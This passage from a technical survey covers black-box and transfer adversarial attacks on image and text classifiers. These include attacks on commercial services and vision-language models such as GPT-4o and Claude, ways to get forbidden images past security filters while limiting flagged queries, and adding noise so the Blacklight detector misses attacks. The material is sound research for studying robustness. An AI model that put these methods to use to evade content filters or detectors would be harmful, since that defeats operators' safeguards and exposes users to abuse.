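Generating the direction takes no queries, although choosing the best block size takes about 15 on an ordinary model. Why the direction works is less certain than the result. Liu and colleagues argue that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images. The correlation for brightness was 0.81 on one vision transformer but only 0.03 on the ResNet-50, even though brightness matters more than colour in all the models they tested.

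The second stage flips signs much as ADBA does, but it never splits a run of neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting direction. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, this reduces about 150,000 colour values to 11,000 units.

The theory behind the attack concerns how many signs this kind of search gets right. For the block version of RayS, Liu and colleagues prove that the final direction $v$ satisfies

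$$\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot v \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|_1}{G}\,(1-\varpi)$$

where $g$ is the true gradient of the loss, $G$ is an upper limit on any one sensitivity, and $\varpi$ adds up the errors from choosing the wrong blocks. The left side is the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones. In the toy classifier, the first factor on the right is 10/4 = 2.5. If there are no block errors, the difference must be at least 2.5, and with four features this is possible only if every sign is right. The bound is weak when a few features have most of the sensitivity, because $\|g\|_1/G$ is then small.

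The paper proves that, for its own attack, the expected share of correct signs after any number of queries is at least as high as with equal-sized blocks. The proof assumes that neighbouring values tend to share a sign and that the starting direction is slightly better than chance. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurements, in which the most sensitive 2% of values changed sign at almost every pixel in convolutional networks. Neither result predicts how many queries a given network will withstand.

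The experiments answer that question more directly. This table gives the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each untargeted attack fooled a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

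At the highest limit, DPAttack used a median of 39 queries and an average of 180, while ADBA used a median of 102 and an average of 249. With a limit of 1,000, DPAttack's successful attacks averaged 131 queries. Square Attack, which had access to scores, needed about as many in comparable tests by Javeri and colleagues. The two studies used different images, but hiding the scores evidently no longer adds many queries to an untargeted L∞ attack on an ordinary classifier.

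The comparison with HopSkipJump is less convincing. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of the images within 5,000 queries. In its developers' tests on a ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so the perturbations for at least half of the images were well within the budget. Liu and colleagues may have used weaker settings for HopSkipJump.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks on four commercial image-labelling services with the same budget. DPAttack succeeded on 100% of the images against Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% against Baidu and 75% against Tencent, with an average of about 20 queries. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. On an ImageNet model trained to resist attacks, DPAttack did only slightly better than ADBA, with a success rate of 48.5% within 1,000 queries compared with 45.0%.

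### When some answers cost more than others

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that the number of queries alone is a poor measure of an attack on a security filter, because flagged queries are riskier for the attacker than accepted ones. When someone tries to get a forbidden picture past a filter, an accepted test image does not expose them, but each flagged one may lead to a suspended account. Ordinary label-only attacks query both sides of the boundary about equally, so around half of their queries are flagged. The paper's attacks make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some make far more queries in total.

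Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, show how the extra accepted queries made to avoid flags can cancel the benefit. Their example assumes that the social network X suspends an account after 10 violations and allows 2,400 posts a day. A version of HopSkipJump built to avoid flags makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries use up 10 accounts, while the accepted ones use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit.

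They therefore give each accepted query a weight of 1 and each flagged query a weight of $c$, and minimise the total. The first change is to the boundary search, where the attacker tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the accepted end of the remaining interval instead of its midpoint. With $c=1$ this is ordinary bisection, and as $c$ grows it approaches a series of small steps from the accepted end.

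In the toy classifier, let A be the flagged answer, counted as $c=99$ harmless answers, and let the search again run from $x_1$ = 0 to 0.5. Bisection finds the boundary to within 0.001 in nine steps, but four of them return A, so the total is 4 × 99 + 5 = 401. The uneven search moves up by 1% of the remaining interval each time. It gets 160 harmless answers before its first A, which leaves an interval of the same width for a total of 160 + 99 = 259.

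The second change, from Salmani and colleagues, moves the centre of the probes off the boundary, away from the original input and into the accepted region, so that fewer probes cross back. If the toy attacker moves to $x_1$ = 0.32 and uses probes of length 0.1, only the probe (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which has the steepest slope, returns A. The rare flagged answers are more informative, so they get more weight. If 90% of the answers are harmless, each flagged answer counts nine times as much as a harmless one.

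These weights are the same, up to a constant, as those HopSkipJump gets by subtracting the average answer. Salmani and colleagues add a way to choose the distance. Moving further lowers the average cost of a probe but also makes each probe less informative, so they calculate the best distance for a given $c$, assuming the boundary is locally flat.

They tested both changes on 500 ImageNet images. For HopSkipJump on one of the networks, the median L2 distances were:

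| Cost of a flagged query | Total cost allowed | Original attack | Uneven search | Shifted probes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.16 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 4.09 | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 19.07 | 14.62 | 12.28 |

Shifting the probes helps more than changing the search because HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate the perpendicular. Using both changes is not always best. For CGBA, a related attack, shifted probes alone gave a smaller distance (5.73) than both changes together (6.23) when each flagged query was weighted at 1,000. The attacker also has to guess $c$ in advance, because a service is unlikely to publish how many violations it tolerates.

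A service can also watch for streams of nearly identical queries, regardless of the answers it returns. When Liu and colleagues ran an unmodified DPAttack against a vision transformer, Blacklight, a detector of this kind, detected the attack on 76.5% of images. After they added random noise to each query, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and the attack's success rate within 100 queries rose from 24.5% to 43%.

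## Borrowing sensitivities from a substitute model

An attacker who can make few or no queries to the target can run a white-box attack on a substitute model and send the target only the finished input. If the target also misclassifies it, the adversarial example has transferred. The attacker gets no feedback from the target while building the input, so they can't correct errors in the substitute's sensitivities.

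### Training a substitute on the target's labels

A substitute needs training data, and collecting and labelling thousands of examples is expensive. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had the target do the labelling. Their algorithm needs only the predicted class for each query:

1. Collect a small starting set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and choose a network that suits the task.
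2. Ask the target for the label of every input that does not have one yet.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each input $x$ in the set, add a new input a short distance away.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for a few rounds.

Line 4 uses the substitute's Jacobian. If $c$ is the label that the target gave to $x$, and $F_c$ is the substitute's output for that class, the new input is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big)$$

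with a step size $\lambda$ of 0.1. The attacker therefore uses sensitivities to choose the queries before using them to choose a perturbation. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying random noise, but substitutes trained on it learned nothing useful.

Suppose the current substitute for the toy classifier has weights (3, −1, −1, 2). The starting point is labelled A, so the new input is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6). There $s$ is 1.0 and the label is still A, so the attacker learns little. A step the other way gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4), where $s$ is −0.2 and the label is B, so the boundary must lie between the starting point and this input.

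Papernot and colleagues found it useful to reverse the step every few rounds. After nine rounds, a substitute network trained this way agreed with a target network on 89.28% of test digits, compared with 78.01% without reversals. They suggest that reversals help because steps in a constant direction eventually reach the limits of the valid pixel range. The toy example suggests that reversals may also help because the original formula moves inputs away from the substitute's boundary.

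The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images and ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. If the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round after the third, the total falls to 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600. In the nine-round test, sampling inputs this way lowered the agreement from 89.28% to 82.90%.

### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues had MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, train a digit classifier on 50,000 MNIST images. The classifier was 94.97% accurate, and the service returned only its labels. The researchers started from 150 other MNIST images and, after six rounds, had a substitute that was 81.20% accurate. They then applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop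 trackpad instead, the substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the examples. The paper gives the number of labels as 6,400, which fits the hand-drawn set because it equals 100 × 2⁶. By the same formula, starting from 150 images would take 9,600 labels.

For the models hosted by Amazon and Google they began with 100 images and also tried logistic regression as a substitute. These are the shares of examples that each service misclassified, again with $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

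| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

Amazon's model was a form of logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler substitute did so well after 800 queries. The figures include digits that the services got wrong without any attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google and 5% for MetaMind. A change of 0.3 per pixel is also easy to see. The results are historical evidence that the method worked on remote models, but these were all small digit classifiers that the researchers had asked the services to train.

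A substitute can produce transferable examples without being an accurate copy of the target. On traffic signs, a substitute that started from 500 images was only 60.12% accurate, yet its examples transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. The type of network mattered more than accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ on a digit classifier, 76% of the examples transferred from a substitute with the target's own architecture, 61–66% from other convolutional networks, and 43–54% from networks without convolutional layers.

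### How much of the attack survives the transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what a wrong gradient costs the attacker. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the substitute's loss and $g$ that of the target's. Under L2, the best step on the substitute is $\varepsilon\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. As long as the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, the step raises it by

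$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would gain $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers. The other factor, $\|g\|_2$, depends only on the target, and a target with small gradients resists every substitute.

The toy substitute with weights (3, −1, −1, 2) has the wrong sign for $x_3$. A sign step based on it lowers the real $s$ by $4\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon = 6\varepsilon$, instead of $10\varepsilon$. Under L2 the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.71. Under L1 the attacker changes only the most sensitive feature, and both models agree that this is $x_1$:

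| Norm | Share of the white-box gain | Change needed with full access | Change needed with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.067 |
| L2 | 0.71 | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| L1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An attacker who can't query the target can't calculate these shares, so must leave a margin by using a larger perturbation than is needed to fool the substitute. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the whole perturbation budget to make the substitute as confidently wrong as possible, instead of stopping at its decision boundary.

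They tested the theory on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, training targets and substitutes on separate sets of 5,900 images and sending no queries to the targets. The more closely a substitute's gradient matched the target's, the closer the transfer attack came to the white-box attack, and the correlation was statistically significant. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the images worked nearly as well.

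Attacks transferred better from simpler substitutes. For each type of model, the researchers compared a weakly regularised version with a strongly regularised one (regularisation is a training penalty that favours smoother functions). The smoother version was the better substitute in every case. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that depend on the particular training images, and an attack may climb one that the target's loss doesn't have. However, fooling a smooth substitute takes a larger perturbation.

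The target model does not need a gradient. Adversarial examples made on other models also fooled random forests, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

Papernot and colleagues had instead compared the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients over 10,000 digits. A statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the signs were independent. The signs agreed most often in the middle of the image, where the digits are. But the test can't be used to rank substitutes, because the substitute whose adversarial examples transferred best had the lowest score for dependence.

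### Transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

Results on large image networks seem to contradict this account. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five ImageNet networks with 100 photographs and reported that the networks' gradients were orthogonal to one another. Even so, untargeted examples made on one network fooled a different network 61–95% of the time.

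The size of the perturbations is part of the reason they transfer between models whose gradients look almost perpendicular. They typically changed each colour value by about 23 on the scale from 0 to 255. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that gives an L2 length of about 35 when the values are rescaled to 0–1. HopSkipJump found wrong answers on a ResNet-50 at a median distance of 0.84. If the target were linear and its boundary about that close, a cosine of 0.84/35, or 0.024, between the two models' gradients would be enough for the perturbation to reach the boundary. Such gradients would look almost perpendicular, but their cosine would still be about nine times the 0.0026 typical of two random directions with 150,528 features. Much smaller perturbations fooled the substitute but transferred badly, which fits this explanation.

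However, a linear approximation is unlikely to hold over such a long distance. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' decision boundaries line up well, even though their gradients at the original image do not. Gradient alignment is therefore a better guide when the perturbations are small or the models are similar. For example, *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared small networks protected by different defences and found that the cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly.

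### Avoiding a perturbation that fits only the substitute

Repeating sensitivity estimation and perturbation selection makes an attack stronger on the substitute but can make it weaker on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured this in a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. They made most of the untargeted examples on a ResNet-50, from 1,000 images and with an L∞ budget of 16/255. One full-budget sign step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and another convolutional network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. Ten small steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but VGG-16 on only 36.5% and ViT, a vision transformer, on only 7.5%.

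One reason is that the substitute's gradients can become less and less like the target model's after the first few steps of an iterative attack, as *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found by comparing them. *S⁴ST* (2024) describes a further problem with targeted attacks. The substitute's score for the target class soon gets close to 1, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stops improving while the image is still far from being assigned to that class by any other model.

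Most remedies change the first step, replacing the gradient at one point of one model with an average. An attacker can average over transformed copies of the input:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(T_j(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Each $T_j$ is a random change that should preserve the correct answer, such as resizing and padding the image, shifting it, or rotating blocks of it. Backpropagation continues through the transformation to the original pixels. Averaging the gradients removes most of the contribution from patterns that work only at exact pixel positions, but keeps the contribution from patterns that still work after the changes. Some attacks similarly sample the gradient at random points near the current input to find broad regions of high loss instead of narrow peaks.

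An ensemble averages over several substitutes. Suppose the attacker of the toy classifier has a second substitute with weights (5, −2, 3, −1), which has the wrong sign for $x_4$. The average of the two substitutes' weights is (4, −1.5, 1, 0.5), which has every sign right, so the sign step regains the full $10\varepsilon$. This works because the two models make different mistakes, and averaging would not remove a mistake they shared. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) notes that gradients differ most between convolutional networks and vision transformers, so an ensemble with both kinds should work against more targets. In practice, attackers average the models' logits, scores or losses.

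Momentum serves the same purpose, by favouring directions that persist along the path over those that appear only at a single point. The benchmark shows how much each change helps. All the figures are success rates for untargeted attacks, and Swin is another vision transformer:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
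| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum, resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Momentum, gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| Momentum, ensemble of four convolutional networks | 99.4% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

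The ensemble includes both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, so only its last two figures measure transfer. MEF searches for points where the loss stays high even where it is lowest nearby. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations of the input and performed best overall in the benchmark.

These rates do not account for differences in computation. Every attack in the table takes ten steps except the single sign step, but a step that averages $N$ gradients needs $N$ times as much computation. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did worse than older ones. The attack in the fifth row averaged 52.7% over all 13 test models, while two later gradient methods averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. They blame unfair comparisons, in which developers test a new attack only against weak or unrelated alternatives.

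### Where transfer fails

High success rates against ordinary networks do not carry over to all defended ones. On ViT, MEF succeeded about nine times as often as the plain ten-step attack, but on the benchmark's adversarially trained model it scored 47.6% to the plain attack's 39.7%. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, and scores that hardly depend on the attack suggest that the model would have misclassified many of those images even without an attack. OPS did better, at 60.9%. Papernot and colleagues found a clearer failure in 2016. When they trained a target digit classifier on fast-gradient-sign examples with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, examples of that size fooled their substitute 93.55% of the time and the target 1.31% of the time.

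Hitting a chosen class is harder still, because the target must make one specific mistake. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples almost never transferred with their intended label when made on a single network, but a large share did when made on an ensemble. Attacks using a single substitute have improved since then. The targeted attack with the highest average success in the 2026 benchmark, L2T, learns which transformations to combine at each step. With 300 steps on a ResNet-50, it made VGG-16 predict the chosen class on 80.5% of images, Swin on 84.3% and ViT on 41.5%. Another method, SU, succeeded on every image against the ResNet-50 itself but on only 0.9% against ViT.

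L2T reached the chosen class on only 0.0% to 2.9% of images against four of the five defences, and most other targeted attacks did no better. OPS is listed at 36.3% to 48.8% against the same four. That result is hard to explain and needs an independent check, because OPS reached the chosen class on only 13.0% to 34.3% of images for the undefended models other than its substitute.

### Commercial vision-language models

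Liu and colleagues showed in 2016 that adversarial examples from their ensembles could fool Clarifai's image service without querying it to train a substitute. The commercial systems in recent tests are vision-language models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) explains that these are difficult targets because the attacker doesn't know their architecture, their training data or the tasks their developers fine-tuned them for.

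A common substitute is CLIP, a publicly available model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers, placing matching pairs close together. The attacker can differentiate the similarity between an image and a caption with respect to every pixel. This similarity can serve as the loss even though the target model outputs free text. In a targeted attack, the attacker changes the pixels to make the image more similar to a false caption.

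*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP in this way with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded on 80% of images against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% against GPT-4 and 54% against GPT-4o. GPT-4 identified 10% of the images as attacks, and GPT-4o identified 24%. Four earlier transfer methods that could fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers succeeded on only 4% to 9% of images against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These low rates were evidently due more to the limits of the earlier methods than to any robustness of the model.

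Other results vary just as widely. One earlier attack, which combined an ensemble with random changes to the image's frequencies, succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* claims success rates over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) used an ensemble and randomly transformed inputs for every attack it tested on commercial models. With this setup, two older methods succeeded on 45.7% and 64.3% of images against GPT-4o. The paper reports that its own attack beat the earlier ones on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

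The models can't be fairly ranked by these percentages, because the tests measure different things. One test requires the model to give an answer the attacker chose, while another measures whether the model's text still matches the original picture, and a description can stop matching in many ways. The developers of the attacks also ran the tests. The results show that attackers can transfer examples to commercial systems without a close copy of them, at least with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the 8/255 common in tests on small images.

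### Guiding queries with a substitute

If the attacker can send some queries, the substitute no longer has to be right. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, use it to improve the random probes of a score-based attack. Let $v$ be the substitute's gradient, scaled to length 1. Each probe direction is a mixture of $v$ and a random direction $r$ of length 1 perpendicular to it:

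$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the attacker relies on the substitute. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the probes are almost purely random, and when $\lambda = 1$, they all point along $v$.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the cosine $\alpha$ between $v$ and the target's gradient, and the attacker can estimate $\alpha$ from a few queries. One probe along $v$ gives the slope in that direction. Dividing this slope by the length of the target's gradient gives $\alpha$, and the length follows from the slopes along $S$ random directions $w_j$ of length 1:

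$$\|g\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}(w_j\cdot g)^2}$$

For the toy classifier, the four probes used earlier had slopes of 2, 4, −1 and 3. Their squares sum to 30, and $d$ and $S$ are both 4, so the formula gives the exact length, $\sqrt{30}$. The slope along (3, −1, −1, 2)/√15 is 3.87, and dividing by 5.48 gives the cosine of 0.71. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues used ten random directions and remeasured the length only every ten steps.

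With $q$ probes per estimate, they proved that the attacker should ignore the substitute if $\alpha^2$ is at most $1/(d+2q-2)$ and rely on it entirely if $\alpha^2$ is at least $(2q-1)/(d+2q-2)$. For a 299 × 299 colour photograph and 50 probes, these limits correspond to cosines of 0.002 and 0.019. A substitute whose gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's can therefore be more useful than 50 random queries.

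They attacked three ImageNet networks under L2, with a ResNet-152 as the substitute and at most 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks:

| Target | Random probes | Guided probes | Guided probes using neighbouring pixels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 232 |

Success rates were at least 97.7% in every case, so the savings did not come from giving up on difficult images. The largest saving, 61%, was on the ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the substitute. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 helped much less, averaging 1,119 queries on Inception v3. The substitute's gradient became less useful as the attack went on, which agrees with the drift seen in pure transfer attacks. Here, though, the attacker can measure the drift and shift towards random probes.

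Queries can also help correct the substitute's loss. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (2022) notes that successful white-box attacks usually end in a wrong class that the model ranked near the top before the attack. An attacker can use a few queries to learn how the target ranks the classes, then change the substitute's loss to bring the substitute's gradient closer to the target's.

The same idea works when the target model returns only labels. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes a version of the Boundary Attack in which the substitute's gradient biases the random sideways moves. Its developers found that it could use even substitutes too weak for direct transfer. The attack rejects bad moves, so they use up queries but don't spoil the perturbation.

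## Words, program features and other discrete inputs

A sensitivity estimates the effect of a small change in a feature, but many inputs cannot change by small amounts. There is no word halfway between "good" and "fine", and an Android app either requests a permission or does not. The attacker has to replace a whole word or switch a feature on, and so must use the derivative to predict the effect of a much larger change than the one it measures.

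### Predicting the effect of a swap

A text classifier first turns each character or word into numbers. The simplest encoding, called one-hot, gives every position in the text a list with one entry for each symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the symbol that is there is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ therefore lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, put this change into the usual linear approximation of the loss:

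$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for symbol $b$ at position $i$. It has a derivative even though the text does not contain $b$ there, so one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible swap. Measuring the swaps exactly would take one forward pass each, or 13,800 passes for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols.

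The formula also works for whole words. Most networks convert each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, $e$, and the estimate becomes $(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} L$. The embeddings of two words can be far apart, so the gradient at one may poorly predict the loss at the other.

The toy classifier with the extra ReLU shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose it reads a text of four words, each represented by one number, and all four numbers are 0.5. The output $s'$ is 0.40, so the answer is A, and the attacker wants B. Three of the words have one acceptable replacement each:

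| Swap | Predicted $s'$ | Actual $s'$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word, 0.50 to 0.30 | −0.40 | 1.25 | A |
| Second word, 0.50 to 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.05 | B |
| Third word, 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | A |

The first swap makes the classifier more confident in A because the ReLU switches on below 0.465, even though that swap is clearly the best according to the gradient.

The attacker can reduce this problem by using the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then running the model on each one in the shortlist. In the example, testing the top two swaps finds the one that works. With 13,800 candidates, testing the top few dozen takes little compute and can find a good swap even when the ranking has many errors, but the attacker still misses any good swap ranked too low to make the shortlist.

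HotFlip makes several changes by beam search. At each step it recomputes the gradient on each of the $b$ texts it has kept, extends them by one more flip and keeps the $b$ most promising results. It scores a sequence of flips by adding up their estimated gains, each computed with the earlier flips already applied. The forward pass on each text also shows whether the classifier already misclassifies it. For $r$ flips, the search takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes, while computing the exact loss for every candidate would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

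The attack treats an insertion or deletion as a run of flips, since the later characters in the word all shift by one place. A run of $N$ flips has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{2N}$, and the attack divides the estimated gain by this norm so that it doesn't favor runs just because they are long.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They changed at most 10% of the characters and used a beam search that kept ten texts at each step. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9. At a required confidence of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Keeping only one text at each step was less effective. The changes hardly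 affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Word swaps need stricter rules, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a review changes the correct answer as well as the classifier's. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. That figure depends on the rules and the two-swap limit as much as on the classifier. *OutFlip* (2021) also selects the swap with the largest estimated gain, subject to conditions on similarity and part of speech. Researchers have also applied gradient-guided token search to chat models.

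### Ranking words by removing them

An attacker who sees only scores has no gradient to shortlist with, and trying every replacement for every word takes many queries. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which first finds the words that matter most and then looks for replacements for those. If $F_y(X)$ is the score of the correct class for text $X$, the importance of word $w_i$ is the drop in that score when the attacker deletes the word:

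$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X \setminus w_i)$$

If the deletion changes the predicted class, the attack also adds the rise in the new class's score. Ranking the words in a text takes about one query per word.

Deleting a word is a finite difference with the largest possible step, so it measures how much the word contributes to the answer. A word may contribute a lot even if replacing it with any of its synonyms would not change the score.

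TextFooler then takes the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones, and does the following for each:

1. Collect up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding built to group synonyms, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. Discard any that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if a separate sentence encoder finds that the meaning has changed too much.
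4. Query the model with the rest. If any of them produces a wrong answer, use the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the correct class's score most and go on to the next word.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two steps but changes how each works. The first step now covers a word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, and the second takes replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The attack leaves the original word in BERT's input, because with the word hidden, "I like the cat" could just as well become "I like the dog". A single pass through BERT gives context-dependent candidates for every position. For sentiment classifiers, the attack also removes antonyms, since BERT often produces them alongside synonyms.

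Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on classifiers that were themselves versions of BERT. Without an attack, these classifiers were 95.6% accurate on Yelp reviews, 90.9% on IMDB film reviews and 94.2% on AG's News articles:

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
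| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

By these figures, BERT-Attack fooled the classifiers on 87% to 95% of the texts they had classified correctly, and TextFooler on 85% to 93%. Jin and colleagues report 827 queries for TextFooler on Yelp, not 743. BERT-Attack did worse than TextFooler on SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs where the classifier judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. When the attacks changed the second sentence, accuracy fell to 7.4% with BERT-Attack and 4.0% with TextFooler, though BERT-Attack used only 16 queries to TextFooler's 60. Li and colleagues think that replacements based on context make less sense in very short sentences.

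In some of these successes, the swap changed the correct answer, so the altered text is not a true adversarial example. On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, people's accuracy was 90% on the original pairs and 70% on the pairs altered by BERT-Attack. On film reviews, it fell only from 91% to 85%. For TextFooler, people gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not, so a classifier that changes its answer is right to do so.

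### Ranking, search and replacement rules

TextFooler and BERT-Attack differ in both how they rank words and how they replace them, so comparing their results does not separate the two effects. Looser replacement rules make any attack more effective. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's check on sentence meaning, the attacked model's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack needed 131 queries instead of 166.

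In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the search method by varying it while holding the replacement rules fixed. A search is necessary because a text of $W$ words with $T$ replacements for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For 20 words with five replacements each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion.

They took replacements from a synonym embedding or from one of two dictionaries, HowNet and WordNet, with fixed checks on meaning and grammar for each source. These are some of their results for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. The query averages cover only successful attacks:

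| Search | Success, embedding | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Ranked by length of gradient | 33.2% | 55 | 77.6% | 189 |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Ranked by importance × best replacement | 35.3% | 259 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Best swap anywhere in the text | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
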